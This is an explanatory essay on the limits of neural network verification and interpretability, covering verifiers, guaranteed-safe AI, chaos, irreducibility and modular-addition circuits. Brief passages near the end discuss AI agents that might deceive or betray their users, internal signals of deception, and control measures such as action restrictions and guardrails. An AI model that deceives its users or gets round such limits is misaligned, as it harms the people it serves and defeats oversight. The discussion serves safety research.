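A neural network has no lines of code that describe its steps, but it is made of simple arithmetic, which a program called a verifier can analyse. The verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a description of unsafe outputs. It tries either to prove that no input in the range gives an unsafe output or to find a counterexample, an input that does.

Suppose a network sets a drug dose from a sensor reading x, which can be any number from 0 to 2, and we want to prove that the dose never exceeds 1.5 milligrams. The network has two neurons. Neuron A computes x, neuron B computes x − 1, and both turn negative results into zero. The dose is A − B.

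The quickest method is to work out the range of each neuron. A lies between 0 and 2, and B lies between 0 and 1. The dose therefore cannot exceed the largest A minus the smallest B, which is 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct, but we need 1.5. It is too high because it combines A = 2, which requires x = 2, with B = 0, which requires x to be at most 1.

The verifier can then split the problem at the point where B switches on:

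1. If x is at most 1, B is zero, so the dose is x, which is at most 1.
2. If x is more than 1, both neurons are on, so the dose is x − (x − 1) = 1.

The dose therefore never exceeds 1 milligram, and the proof needed only two cases.

With 300 neurons there could be 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. Usually there are far fewer, because many neurons stay on, or stay off, for the whole range of inputs. Sometimes the verifier doesn't need to split the problem into cases at all. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one of three inputs can vary from 0 to 1. The score for one answer stays between 15 and 22, and the score for the other between 46 and 55, so the second answer always scores higher.

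They also found a way to make large networks smaller. Their program merges neurons that behave similarly and widens the output ranges to allow for the error. A proof that works for the smaller network also holds for the original. If the proof fails, the program restores some of the neurons and tries again.

### From 300 neurons to 138 million weights

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved, by a reduction from SAT, that this kind of verification is NP-complete. Suppose a SAT problem contains the clause "A or not B", with 1 for true and 0 for false. A neuron that computes B − A and turns negative results into zero gives 1 only if A is false and B is true, the one setting that breaks the clause. We can build such a neuron for every clause and add up their outputs. If extra neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1, the total can be zero only if the SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that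 was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every SAT problem.

In the same paper, Katz and colleagues verified networks meant for real use. The networks advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision, and would replace a table of about two gigabytes. The 45 networks each have 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. One specification requires that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never reports that the way is clear. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some did not finish.

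Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that verifiers now solve all of these problems quickly. The competition included 186 questions about the aircraft networks, with a limit of about two minutes each, and three programs answered every one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182.

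About a third of its answers were about one set of very small networks, so the results for each set are more informative than the total. The table gives some of these results.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
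| Classify small images (transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classify small images (100 kinds) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classify large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner answered every question about the largest network, though some of those questions allowed only a single pixel to change. It failed on many questions about transformers with about 70,000 parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, multiply together numbers that both depend on the input, which makes it harder to calculate tight ranges.

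These percentages do not measure how often verification would succeed in practice, because the people who propose the questions often remove the easy ones. For the transformers, they also removed most questions with a known counterexample. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but with so few counterexamples in the set, it would be hard to catch a verifier that wrongly reports proofs.

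Verifiers do make such mistakes, since they are ordinary software. The competition's winner gave one wrong answer and the fourth-placed program gave 94. Most verifiers also reason about exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results, which can matter when an output is very close to the limit. The organisers want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Isabelle checks the proofs for seL4.

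Vibecheck, the second-place program, gave no wrong answers and solved only 56 fewer questions than the winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

### Proofs about transformers

Language models are far larger than most of the networks in the competition. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes tests on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. In 20 of 50 samples, the method confirmed that tiny changes to the numbers representing the input would not change the predicted next word. The researchers had to double the calculated margins of error to avoid wrong results, and they chose that factor by experiment, so the results are strong evidence but not quite proofs. Today's largest models have thousands of times as many parameters as GPT-2.

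Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that the worst case is much harder for transformers than for the networks Katz and colleagues studied. They studied the problem of deciding whether a simplified transformer, which accepts or rejects each text it reads, accepts any text at all. This is a safety question if "accept" stands for "misbehave". The problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed to solve it grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. This limit does not depend on an unproven assumption, unlike the belief that NP-hard problems have no fast general method.

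Bergsträßer and colleagues' proof uses transformers that count. For example, a transformer could accept a text only if it lists the numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, with a marker after each. At every marker, the transformer looks back to the previous one and checks that the number has gone up by one. With four digits, the text must have 16 entries, and each extra digit doubles the number of entries. By arranging such lists in rows and comparing each row with the one before, the researchers built fairly small transformers whose shortest accepted text has at least 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> symbols. If n is 9, that is about 10<sup>154</sup> symbols.

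Nobody will ever type such a text, and real models limit the length of their inputs. With a limit of a million words, for example, anyone could check a proposed counterexample by running the model on it, so the problem is no harder than an NP-complete one. That can still be very hard, as the competition shows. It is also unclear whether training ever produces transformers that count in this way. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot count this way and might be easier to verify.

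### What should be proved?

Verifiers may eventually handle much larger networks, but they will still need a specification. De Millo and colleagues pointed out in 1979 that people's requirements are informal and programs are formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal. A proof cannot show that this step was right.

For the aircraft networks this step is short, because each of the five inputs means something to a pilot. The input to an image network is thousands of brightness values, and nobody can write down which combinations show a pedestrian, which is largely why engineers train a network for the task. They therefore usually prove something easier, such as that tiny changes in brightness do not alter the label. Such a proof does not show that the original label was correct.

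The sentence networks in the competition illustrate the same difficulty. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers took such a question, generated variations of it, and turned each one into a list of 30 numbers. The specification requires the network to recognise every point in the smallest box that contains all these lists. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. A user may also phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

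"Harmless" is much harder to specify. Whether instructions for opening a lock do harm depends on who reads them and what that person does next. In Großmann's example, an AI system helps a company improve how a medicine binds to a protein. The work seems safe, but it could become dangerous if a new disease used a similar protein. He adds that people disagree about what they want from AI, that their values change, and that AI systems may themselves change those values.

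Großmann concludes that alignment is neither well defined nor solvable. His examples make it unlikely that one specification will ever cover everything people mean by "safe". But he grants that narrow goals, such as restricting an AI agent to a list of approved actions, can be achieved. Engineers likewise proved useful properties of seL4 without a complete definition of a good operating system.

### Guaranteed safe AI

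In May 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposes extending this kind of proof to the effects of AI on the world. The approach requires a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of harm.

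Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. The world model describes how rain, rivers and gates affect the water level. The specification might require that the chance of the dam overflowing in any year is less than one in a million. The verifier then has to prove that the controller meets this requirement in all the weather the model allows. Nobody has to understand how the controller works. A powerful AI could help write both the model and the proof, as long as people can check them.

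In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Andrew Dickson objected that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself. He argued that for the threats that worry people most, nobody has a good enough model or could collect the data to go with it. For example, engineers might prove that a machine that makes DNA to order never makes any sequence on a list of known dangerous ones. But to prove that it never makes anything dangerous, they would need a model that predicts what every possible sequence would do in a human body.

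Supporters can reply that the model need not be exact. It can cover a wide range of possibilities, and a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup system when events fall outside that range. This works well for the dam, because engineers know roughly what could go wrong and can keep the gates in a safe position. It works less well for an AI system that talks to millions of people, because the model would have to include how they respond and there may be no safe backup.

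A guarantee about one system may also fail to cover several acting together. If each of a hundred trading programs provably never sells more than 1% of a company's shares in a day, together they could still sell all the shares in one day. Großmann makes this point about AI in general. In principle a specification can cover the whole group, but then somebody has to model the entire market.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme based on these ideas, with Dalrymple in charge. The tools for writing specifications have also improved. The 2026 competition introduced a format that can describe several networks and relations between their inputs and outputs. Every set of questions in the main part of the competition was available in this format.

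Bengio has since pursued a weaker kind of assurance. In 2025 he launched the organisation LawZero to build an AI system that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, so that a guardrail can block risky actions. This avoids the need for a complete mathematical definition of harm, but people would have to trust the system's estimates.

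## Chaotic and irreducible systems

To prove that an AI system will do no harm, engineers need a mathematical model of the part of the world it affects. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody can build an adequate model of complex systems such as the human brain. They conclude that no machine will ever be as intelligent as a person.

### The brain as a complex system

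In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith reason roughly as follows:

1. The only way to match human intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
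5. So no machine can match human intelligence.

They mean that this is mathematically impossible, just as it is impossible to write a program that solves the halting problem. They think machines will never reach even the general intelligence of a crow, though they accept that AI succeeds at narrow tasks such as translation. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument and also applies it to the large language models behind chatbots.

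Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features of what Landgrebe and Smith call a complex system. The system's parts and rules change over time, different parts interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is chaotic, and nobody can predict its path by averaging over its possible states.

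Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith never prove that adequate models of such systems are impossible. Instead of giving a proof like Turing's, they go through the known kinds of model and find each one inadequate. They grant that mathematicians will invent new kinds, but say that leading scientists have ruled out a big enough advance, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Their opinions are some evidence for this claim but don't prove it.

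Rapaport also notices that Landgrebe and Smith almost define a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough for use in technology. That definition would make it true that nobody can model a complex system this well, but they would still have to show that the brain is one. Pointing out that the brain is chaotic and always changing isn't enough to show this.

A machine may not need a perfect model. People drive through traffic they cannot predict exactly, and Rapaport argues that a self-driving car only has to have fewer serious accidents than people do. Simon similarly argues that imperfect models are good enough for coping with hurricanes, because to the extent that people cope with them now, it is largely thanks to imperfect computer models.

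Simon also distinguishes copying one particular system from making another of the same type. Meteorologists cannot predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate a realistic hurricane. Similarly, engineers might build a machine with human-level intelligence even if they could never predict what any particular person will do next.

The argument's weakest premise is that software has to emulate the brain, because developers built today's chatbots without emulating one. Rapaport quotes Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Chatbots now routinely hold long conversations, though this does not show they match people at everything. The argument is stronger against plans to copy a particular person's mind into a computer, because the copy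 might have to match that person's brain in great detail.

### How far ahead people can forecast

Chaos is the easiest of the seven features to put into numbers. In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly exponentially. If a measurement is wrong by δ today, the forecast will be wrong by about δe<sup>λt</sup> after t days, where λ is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast stays useful until its error reaches Δ, the largest error we are willing to accept. The time this takes is called the forecast horizon, T:

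T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that errors in temperature double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. If we start with an error of 0.1 degrees and can accept one of 3.2 degrees, the error can grow 32-fold, or double five times, so the forecast is useful for ten days. With instruments a thousand times more accurate, the error could double about ten more times, since 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024, which would add about twenty days. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another twenty.

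According to this formula, a forecast can reach as far ahead as we like if our measurements are accurate enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the weather is harder to predict than that, because errors in small weather patterns grow faster than errors in large ones. An error about a single thundercloud can double within an hour or so, and it then spreads to larger and larger patterns.

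Suppose errors take four days to spread from patterns 500 kilometres wide to patterns 1,000 kilometres wide, two days from 250 to 500, one day from 125 to 250, and so on. Errors in even the smallest patterns would then reach the 1,000-kilometre patterns in less than 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8 days, so better measurements could never extend forecasts of those patterns past the eighth day. In Lorenz's calculation the times shrank more slowly, but their total was still finite. He estimated that forecasters could predict individual clouds about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead, and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

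His result depends on small motions having enough energy. If they had much less, the times would not shrink and their total would have no limit. Dale Durran and Mark Gingrich argued in 2014 that butterflies do not matter in practice, because tiny relative errors in the large patterns ruin a forecast as quickly. But simulations based on physics broadly support a limit, which Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 at about two weeks for day-to-day weather outside the tropics.

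*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) tested this limit with GraphCast, a weather model that learns from past data. The researchers adjusted the model's starting conditions until its output matched the weather that followed. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the model still had some skill after 30 days. But these were not real forecasts, because the adjustments required knowing the later weather. Some of the adjustments probably made up for GraphCast's own faults, since they reduced errors in a different model by at most 21%.

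A model may also seem to predict further ahead than is possible because it leaves out the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) examined four leading machine-learning models that forecast the weather skilfully. In all four, errors spread from smaller patterns to larger ones, but the models struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) found that models that smoothed away less detail had more realistic error growth but made worse forecasts. So a model that forecasts well may still misrepresent how far ahead forecasting is possible, and these experiments have not refuted Lorenz.

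### Weather and climate

A chaotic system's averages may be easy to predict even when nobody can predict its exact state. For example, we can start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3 gives 0.84, then 0.5376, and so on. Errors double at each step on average, so starting numbers that differ by a millionth give completely different results after about 20 steps. Yet for almost every starting number, the long-run average is 0.5, and a third of the results are below 0.25.

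Similarly, nobody knows whether it will rain in Chicago on 14 July next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Climate averages depend mainly on factors such as sunlight and greenhouse gases, and hardly at all on today's winds. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global warming published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, and so were four more after the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

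*Prediction* (2010) notes that the air in an office contains about 10<sup>25</sup> molecules and that each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. But the air's temperature is still easy to measure and predict.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that averages change over time in the systems they care about. For example, the stock market's average return over the past ten years may be little help in predicting its average return over the next ten. This is a fair point about the stock market, but chaos alone does not determine which quantities are predictable, so people have to check in each system.

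Chaos is also less of an obstacle to studying a neural network than to forecasting the weather. Developers can know every weight and input exactly, so they can start a simulation with no error. They cannot know the state of the world in which an AI system acts with the same precision.

### Systems with no shortcut

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues that prediction can fail even when we know the starting conditions exactly. We can work out where the minute hand of a clock will be in a million minutes without watching it. Dividing a million by 60 leaves a remainder of 40, so the hand will be 40 minutes further on. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no such shortcut exists, so that predicting it takes almost as many steps as the system itself takes.

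Many of his examples are elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that all update at the same time. A cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives the next colour for each pattern, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 rules. Some rules quickly turn every cell white, while others produce patterns that look random or contain moving shapes that collide.

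Wolfram strongly suspects that most behaviour that looks complex, in nature and elsewhere, is irreducible. This is a conjecture, and proofs are rare. There is a proof for Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, so a general method for predicting its long-term behaviour would solve the halting problem. Even so, Wolfram notes that we can skip some steps when only a few shapes are present and they are far apart.

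Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), replied that physicists rarely want every detail. They looked for simpler rules that would predict a coarse-grained version of each automaton. To do this, they divided the row into blocks of equal size and chose a way to summarise each block as a single cell. A summary works if we get the same answer in two ways:

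- run the original rule for as many steps as a block has cells, then summarise the result; or
- summarise the starting row, then run the simpler rule for one step.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. It makes a cell black if all three cells in its neighbourhood are black, or if only the left or only the right one is. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. Under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row one step earlier. Going back three steps takes nine black cells, so the blocks follow a simpler rule, in which a block is black after three steps only if it and both its neighbours were black at the start. A run of 30 black cells loses one cell at each end at every step, so we know without running the automaton that it will be gone after 15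 steps.

The summary leaves out details narrower than three cells, which are most of what makes rule 146 look complicated. Changing one of these details at the start can create a difference that spreads without limit through the full pattern but leaves the summary unchanged.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-grained description for 240 of the 256 rules. They did not know whether they had failed on the other 16 because of limited computing power or something deeper. A block of four cells has 16 possible patterns, so there are 65,534 ways to assign each pattern black or white using both colours. For blocks of seven there are about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop, using a program that, like a SAT solver, abandoned a partial solution as soon as it led to a contradiction.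 They found 56 more cases in which one elementary rule summarises another, all with blocks of five or six cells.

The figure of 240 makes irreducible systems look more predictable than they are, because some of the descriptions are barely simpler than the original. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), give two kinds of description for rule 110. One replaces the 64 possible patterns of six cells with 63 symbols. The other, which they call trivial, predicts only that a certain pattern, such as white-black-white-black-white, will never appear after the start. *Prediction* goes too far in concluding from their work that rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable".

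Their better example is an automaton with 14 colours that can also carry out any computation. If some entries in its rule are filled in suitably, a four-colour summary correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the rest. So an irreducible system can have predictable features worth knowing, but it may have none, or they may not be the ones people care about.

### Irreducibility and machine learning

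In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram applies his idea to trained systems. He built grids in which each cell could follow one of two simple rules, and wanted a pattern that would start from one black cell and die out after exactly 50 steps. His program changed the rule at one random place at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse. It reached the goal by a different route each time, but he could see no mechanism that explained why most of the solutions worked. He could easily design a simple solution by hand, but the program did not usually find it.

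He concludes that training picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results. He therefore expects people to find "pockets" of a network that they can understand, but no "general narrative explanation" of the whole.

Wolfram's experiment shows that training can produce a system that works for no simple reason. But that system had only one task, from one starting position. A network that has to handle new photographs or questions is under more pressure to pick up general patterns, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue. We cannot infer from the experiment how many parts of a large language model are understandable, or whether those include the parts that matter for safety.

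Irreducibility also matters most over long runs. People can run a network to see what it will do with one input, but the lack of a shortcut is a bigger problem when an AI agent takes thousands of steps in a world that reacts to it.

### Predicting an AI agent

*The limited upside of interpretability* compares an advanced AI agent to an animal in an ecosystem. Ecologists struggle to predict how an invasive species will affect a new place, because they cannot list in advance everything that will matter and because species create new situations for one another. The paper argues that AI agents will plausibly be irreducible for the same reasons. If so, the most efficient way to find out what an agent will do is to run it in the exact environment where people will use it, and studying its circuits will not be a reliable shortcut.

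The author cites the Human Brain Project as a warning, since it cost $1.6 billion and did not achieve its aim of building a model that could predict a brain's behaviour. Like Hendrycks and Hiscott, who also appeal to complex systems, the author expects more from coarse-grained approaches, such as limiting the actions an agent can take.

In the comments, a reader, Erik, agreed that nobody can predict everything an agent will do, but pointed out that people may not need to. We can't predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but if we know roughly how it works, we can predict that it will win. Researchers might likewise learn from an agent's internals whether it is trying to deceive them. Another reader, Beth, thought the argument would also rule out predicting people, who are very complex too, yet we predict them fairly well from their goals, habits and knowledge.

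A third reader, Beren, doubted the comparison with the brain. Neuroscientists may spend months training mice and then get noisy recordings from a tiny fraction of their neurons, whereas researchers who study an artificial neural network have full access to it. Beren also suspected that the brain project failed because of poor management and unrealistic goals, in which case its failure is weak evidence of irreducibility.

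The author agreed with Beth that people's goals help us predict them, but replied that we learn those goals from behaviour, not from brains. Biologists worked out why animals have a sex drive by studying what animals do, but still know little about which genes produce it. An internal sign of deception that researchers find in tests might mean something else in a situation they haven't tested.

That last worry is reasonable, but it does not depend on irreducibility, and it applies equally to watching the agent, since nobody can run the agent in an exact copy of next year's world first. Erik added that researchers can only find out by experiment whether an agent would betray its users if they give it a chance to do so or make it believe it has one. Looking inside the agent might warn them earlier.

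The author's preferred approach can work even if an agent's behaviour is irreducible. Software that lets an agent email only three addresses sets a firm limit, like the judge that limits the drug dispenser's doses, as long as the agent cannot change the software. But this limit does not cover the content of the messages. To predict whether an agent will deceive the people it writes to, researchers need a description that tracks deception but omits most other details. Neither irreducibility nor chaos rules out such a description, but researchers still have to find one and show that it works in untested situations.

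## Too large to summarise for a human reader

A good description of a neural network might exist but be too long for anyone to read. In their AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. A paragraph is less than a kilobyte, over a billion times smaller than the weights. They reason that if so short an explanation worked, developers could probably have used a far simpler model.

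People who argue that a model is too large to summarise accept that researchers can pick out its main features. But a summary drops the rare cases, and those are often where a system does harm. If a chatbot has ten million conversations a day, a summary that correctly predicts what it will do in 99.9% of them will still be wrong about 10,000 a day.

Sarkar (2022) adds in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that the problem gets worse as models grow. Explanations have to stay about the same length because too much information overwhelms readers, so explanations of larger models have to leave out more.

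Hendrycks and Hiscott reject neuron-by-neuron explanations, but not the goal of understanding models. They recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. For example, researchers can compare a model's activity when it answers honestly and dishonestly, find a pattern that differs, and strengthen or weaken it. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that such methods have made models more honest and harder to attack.

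Their point about rare cases applies to these patterns too, because a pattern that usually accompanies dishonesty might be missing from an unusual lie. Their better reason for preferring larger-scale patterns is that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They also think neuron-level methods have a poor record in large models.

### Hinton and Sutton

Hendrycks and Hiscott quote a 2018 interview with Geoffrey Hinton about networks that recognise pedestrians. Hinton said that if any simple rules could do this, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago."

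Programmers tried for decades to write rules for recognising objects and failed, which is good evidence that no short list of rules is enough. It is weaker evidence that nobody can explain a network that already does the job, because researchers can examine such a network and test their explanations on it, which the programmers could not do. A single decision may also have a short explanation even if the whole network does not. For example, the network might have mistaken a lamppost for a person because somebody had hung a coat on it.

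The computer scientist Rich Sutton makes a similar point about minds in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that methods which use more and more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop building in simple ideas about things like space and objects and build only methods that can discover such things.

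Sutton is giving advice about how to build AI, and he leaves open whether people can study the result. He thinks learning methods must be able to find good approximations to the world's complexity. If they do, researchers may be able to study those approximations.

### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity measures exactly how far a description can be shortened. It is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that produces a given object, such as a file. A file of a million zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program can print it. So does a file of the first million digits of π, although the digits look random.

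Most files have no such program, and we can prove this by counting. Take strings of eight bits, where each bit is 0 or 1. There are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 of them. Programs are also strings of bits, and the number with at most five bits, including the empty one, is

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63.

Each program produces at most one string, so at most 63 of the 256 strings, less than a quarter, have a program that is three or more bits shorter than the string itself. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the general result that, for strings of any given length, fewer than one in 2<sup>c</sup> can be shortened by more than c bits.

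If someone filled a terabyte with the results of coin tosses, the chance that any program could shorten the file by more than 100 bits would be less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>. An exact one-paragraph summary would be practically impossible. The argument from size would be very strong if trained weights were as random as coin tosses.

### Are trained weights like coin tosses?

Training seems to leave patterns in a network's weights. *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (2026) compared the weights of 200 trained models with their random starting values and found evidence that training makes weights easier to compress. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard and Wilson, 2026) tracked networks during training and found that the estimated complexity of the weights fell as the networks learned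 and rose when they began to fit their training examples too closely.

These are only estimates, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, we could use it to write a short program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity of more than a million bits. But because this short program produces the string, the string's complexity would be far below a million bits, which is a contradiction. As *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, finding a short program proves an object is simple, but there is no general way to prove that no shorter program exists.

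The estimates also miss some patterns. A short program usually generates a network's "random" starting weights, so their true complexity is low even though they look patternless.

Even if we knew the length of a network's shortest description, we could not infer whether people can understand the network. In principle, anyone who repeated AlphaZero's chess training with the same program and the same random numbers would get the same weights, so the program is a fairly short description of them. But nobody could learn from reading it why AlphaZero chooses one move over another.

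Adding tiny random amounts to a network's weights can make an exact description of them much longer without changing any of the network's answers. The relevant complexity is that of the network's behaviour. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that this is harder to measure than the length of a program, and that counting weights is a naive way to do it.

### A network that adds on a circle

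A small network that does addition modulo 113 shows how misleading the number of weights can be. This kind of addition works like adding hours on a clock, with 113 in place of 12. We add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The complete table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of this table. The network has about 226,000 parameters, roughly 18 times the number of entries in the table. It soon memorised the training examples but got most of the other sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it rather suddenly started getting nearly all the other sums right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

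Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and concluded that the network uses the following method:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number a goes at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents this point by cos(wa) and sin(wa). It uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the two numbers so that their angles add up, using the school formula cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
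3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). For the right answer, the angle is a whole number of turns, so the score is 1.
4. It adds up the scores from the five circles and chooses the answer with the highest total.

One circle would be unreliable, because some wrong answer is always right next to the right one and scores 0.998. But the neighbours are different on each circle, so if all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

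The network has hundreds of thousands of parameters, but its explanation fits in a paragraph or two. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that such a network is far more complicated than it needs to be, since one line of code can do the same job, but no one could have told this from the network's size.

### How the researchers tested the explanation

A pattern that people see in a network's weights may not affect what the network does. So Nanda and colleagues also altered the network and measured its loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answers more confidently.

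Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%, so the rest had only been making the model's predictions worse. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with formulas, each made of sines and cosines of one frequency, did not change the accuracy.

They also used the explanation to study the network's training. By tracking the five frequencies, they found that the network began to build its circular method after about 1,400 passes, long before its answers to new sums improved. Those answers improved suddenly while the network was discarding what it had memorised, but they could not have predicted when this would happen. They also wrote that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks.

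### One algorithm or several?

Later researchers corrected part of this account. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They reported that small changes in design led some networks to use a different method from the one described above. They called the original method the Clock and the other the Pizza.

A Pizza network computes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. If the points are at 40° and 60°, the midpoint lies in the direction of 50°, which is half the sum of the angles, so the network can calculate the sum from it. This fails when the points are on opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then at the centre and has no direction. The network uses several circles to compensate. One such network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

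If small changes in design produce different algorithms, an explanation of one network may not apply to the next. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of a more general one. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers, and together they leave one. The number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus (113 in the first example), so much larger tables need only a few more frequencies.

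Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of networks and also examined trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found that the supposed Clock networks begin by adding the two points together, as the Pizza networks do, and concluded that the Clock does not arise in practice. If they are right, networks still use the circles but reach the result of step 2 by a different method. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition that found circles. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same kind of trigonometry in a model that works with images of the numbers.

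The early accounts also did not explain how the middle layer works. Researchers had only checked what it does, by running it on every possible input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) found that the layer of a Pizza network approximately calculates the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes the area of a thin rectangle, and these areas add up to roughly the right score.

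With this explanation, Yip and colleagues could calculate a limit on the layer's error from its weights, without trying every input. They propose measuring understanding by how much work it takes to check an explanation. By this measure, someone who has to try every input has not understood the layer at all. When people want a guarantee, this test is more useful than the length of the explanation.

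Researchers needed several attempts to explain a tiny network, even though they already knew exactly what it computes. Nobody has a formula like a + b for most of what a chatbot does.

### Facts with no rule behind them

Some of what a network learns may have no short summary. Suppose we fill the table of 12,769 entries with random numbers from 0 to 112. Listing the entries takes about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes, and by the counting argument, hardly any such table has a much shorter description. A network that has learned the table must store roughly that much information, and a few lines of explanation could not reproduce its answers.

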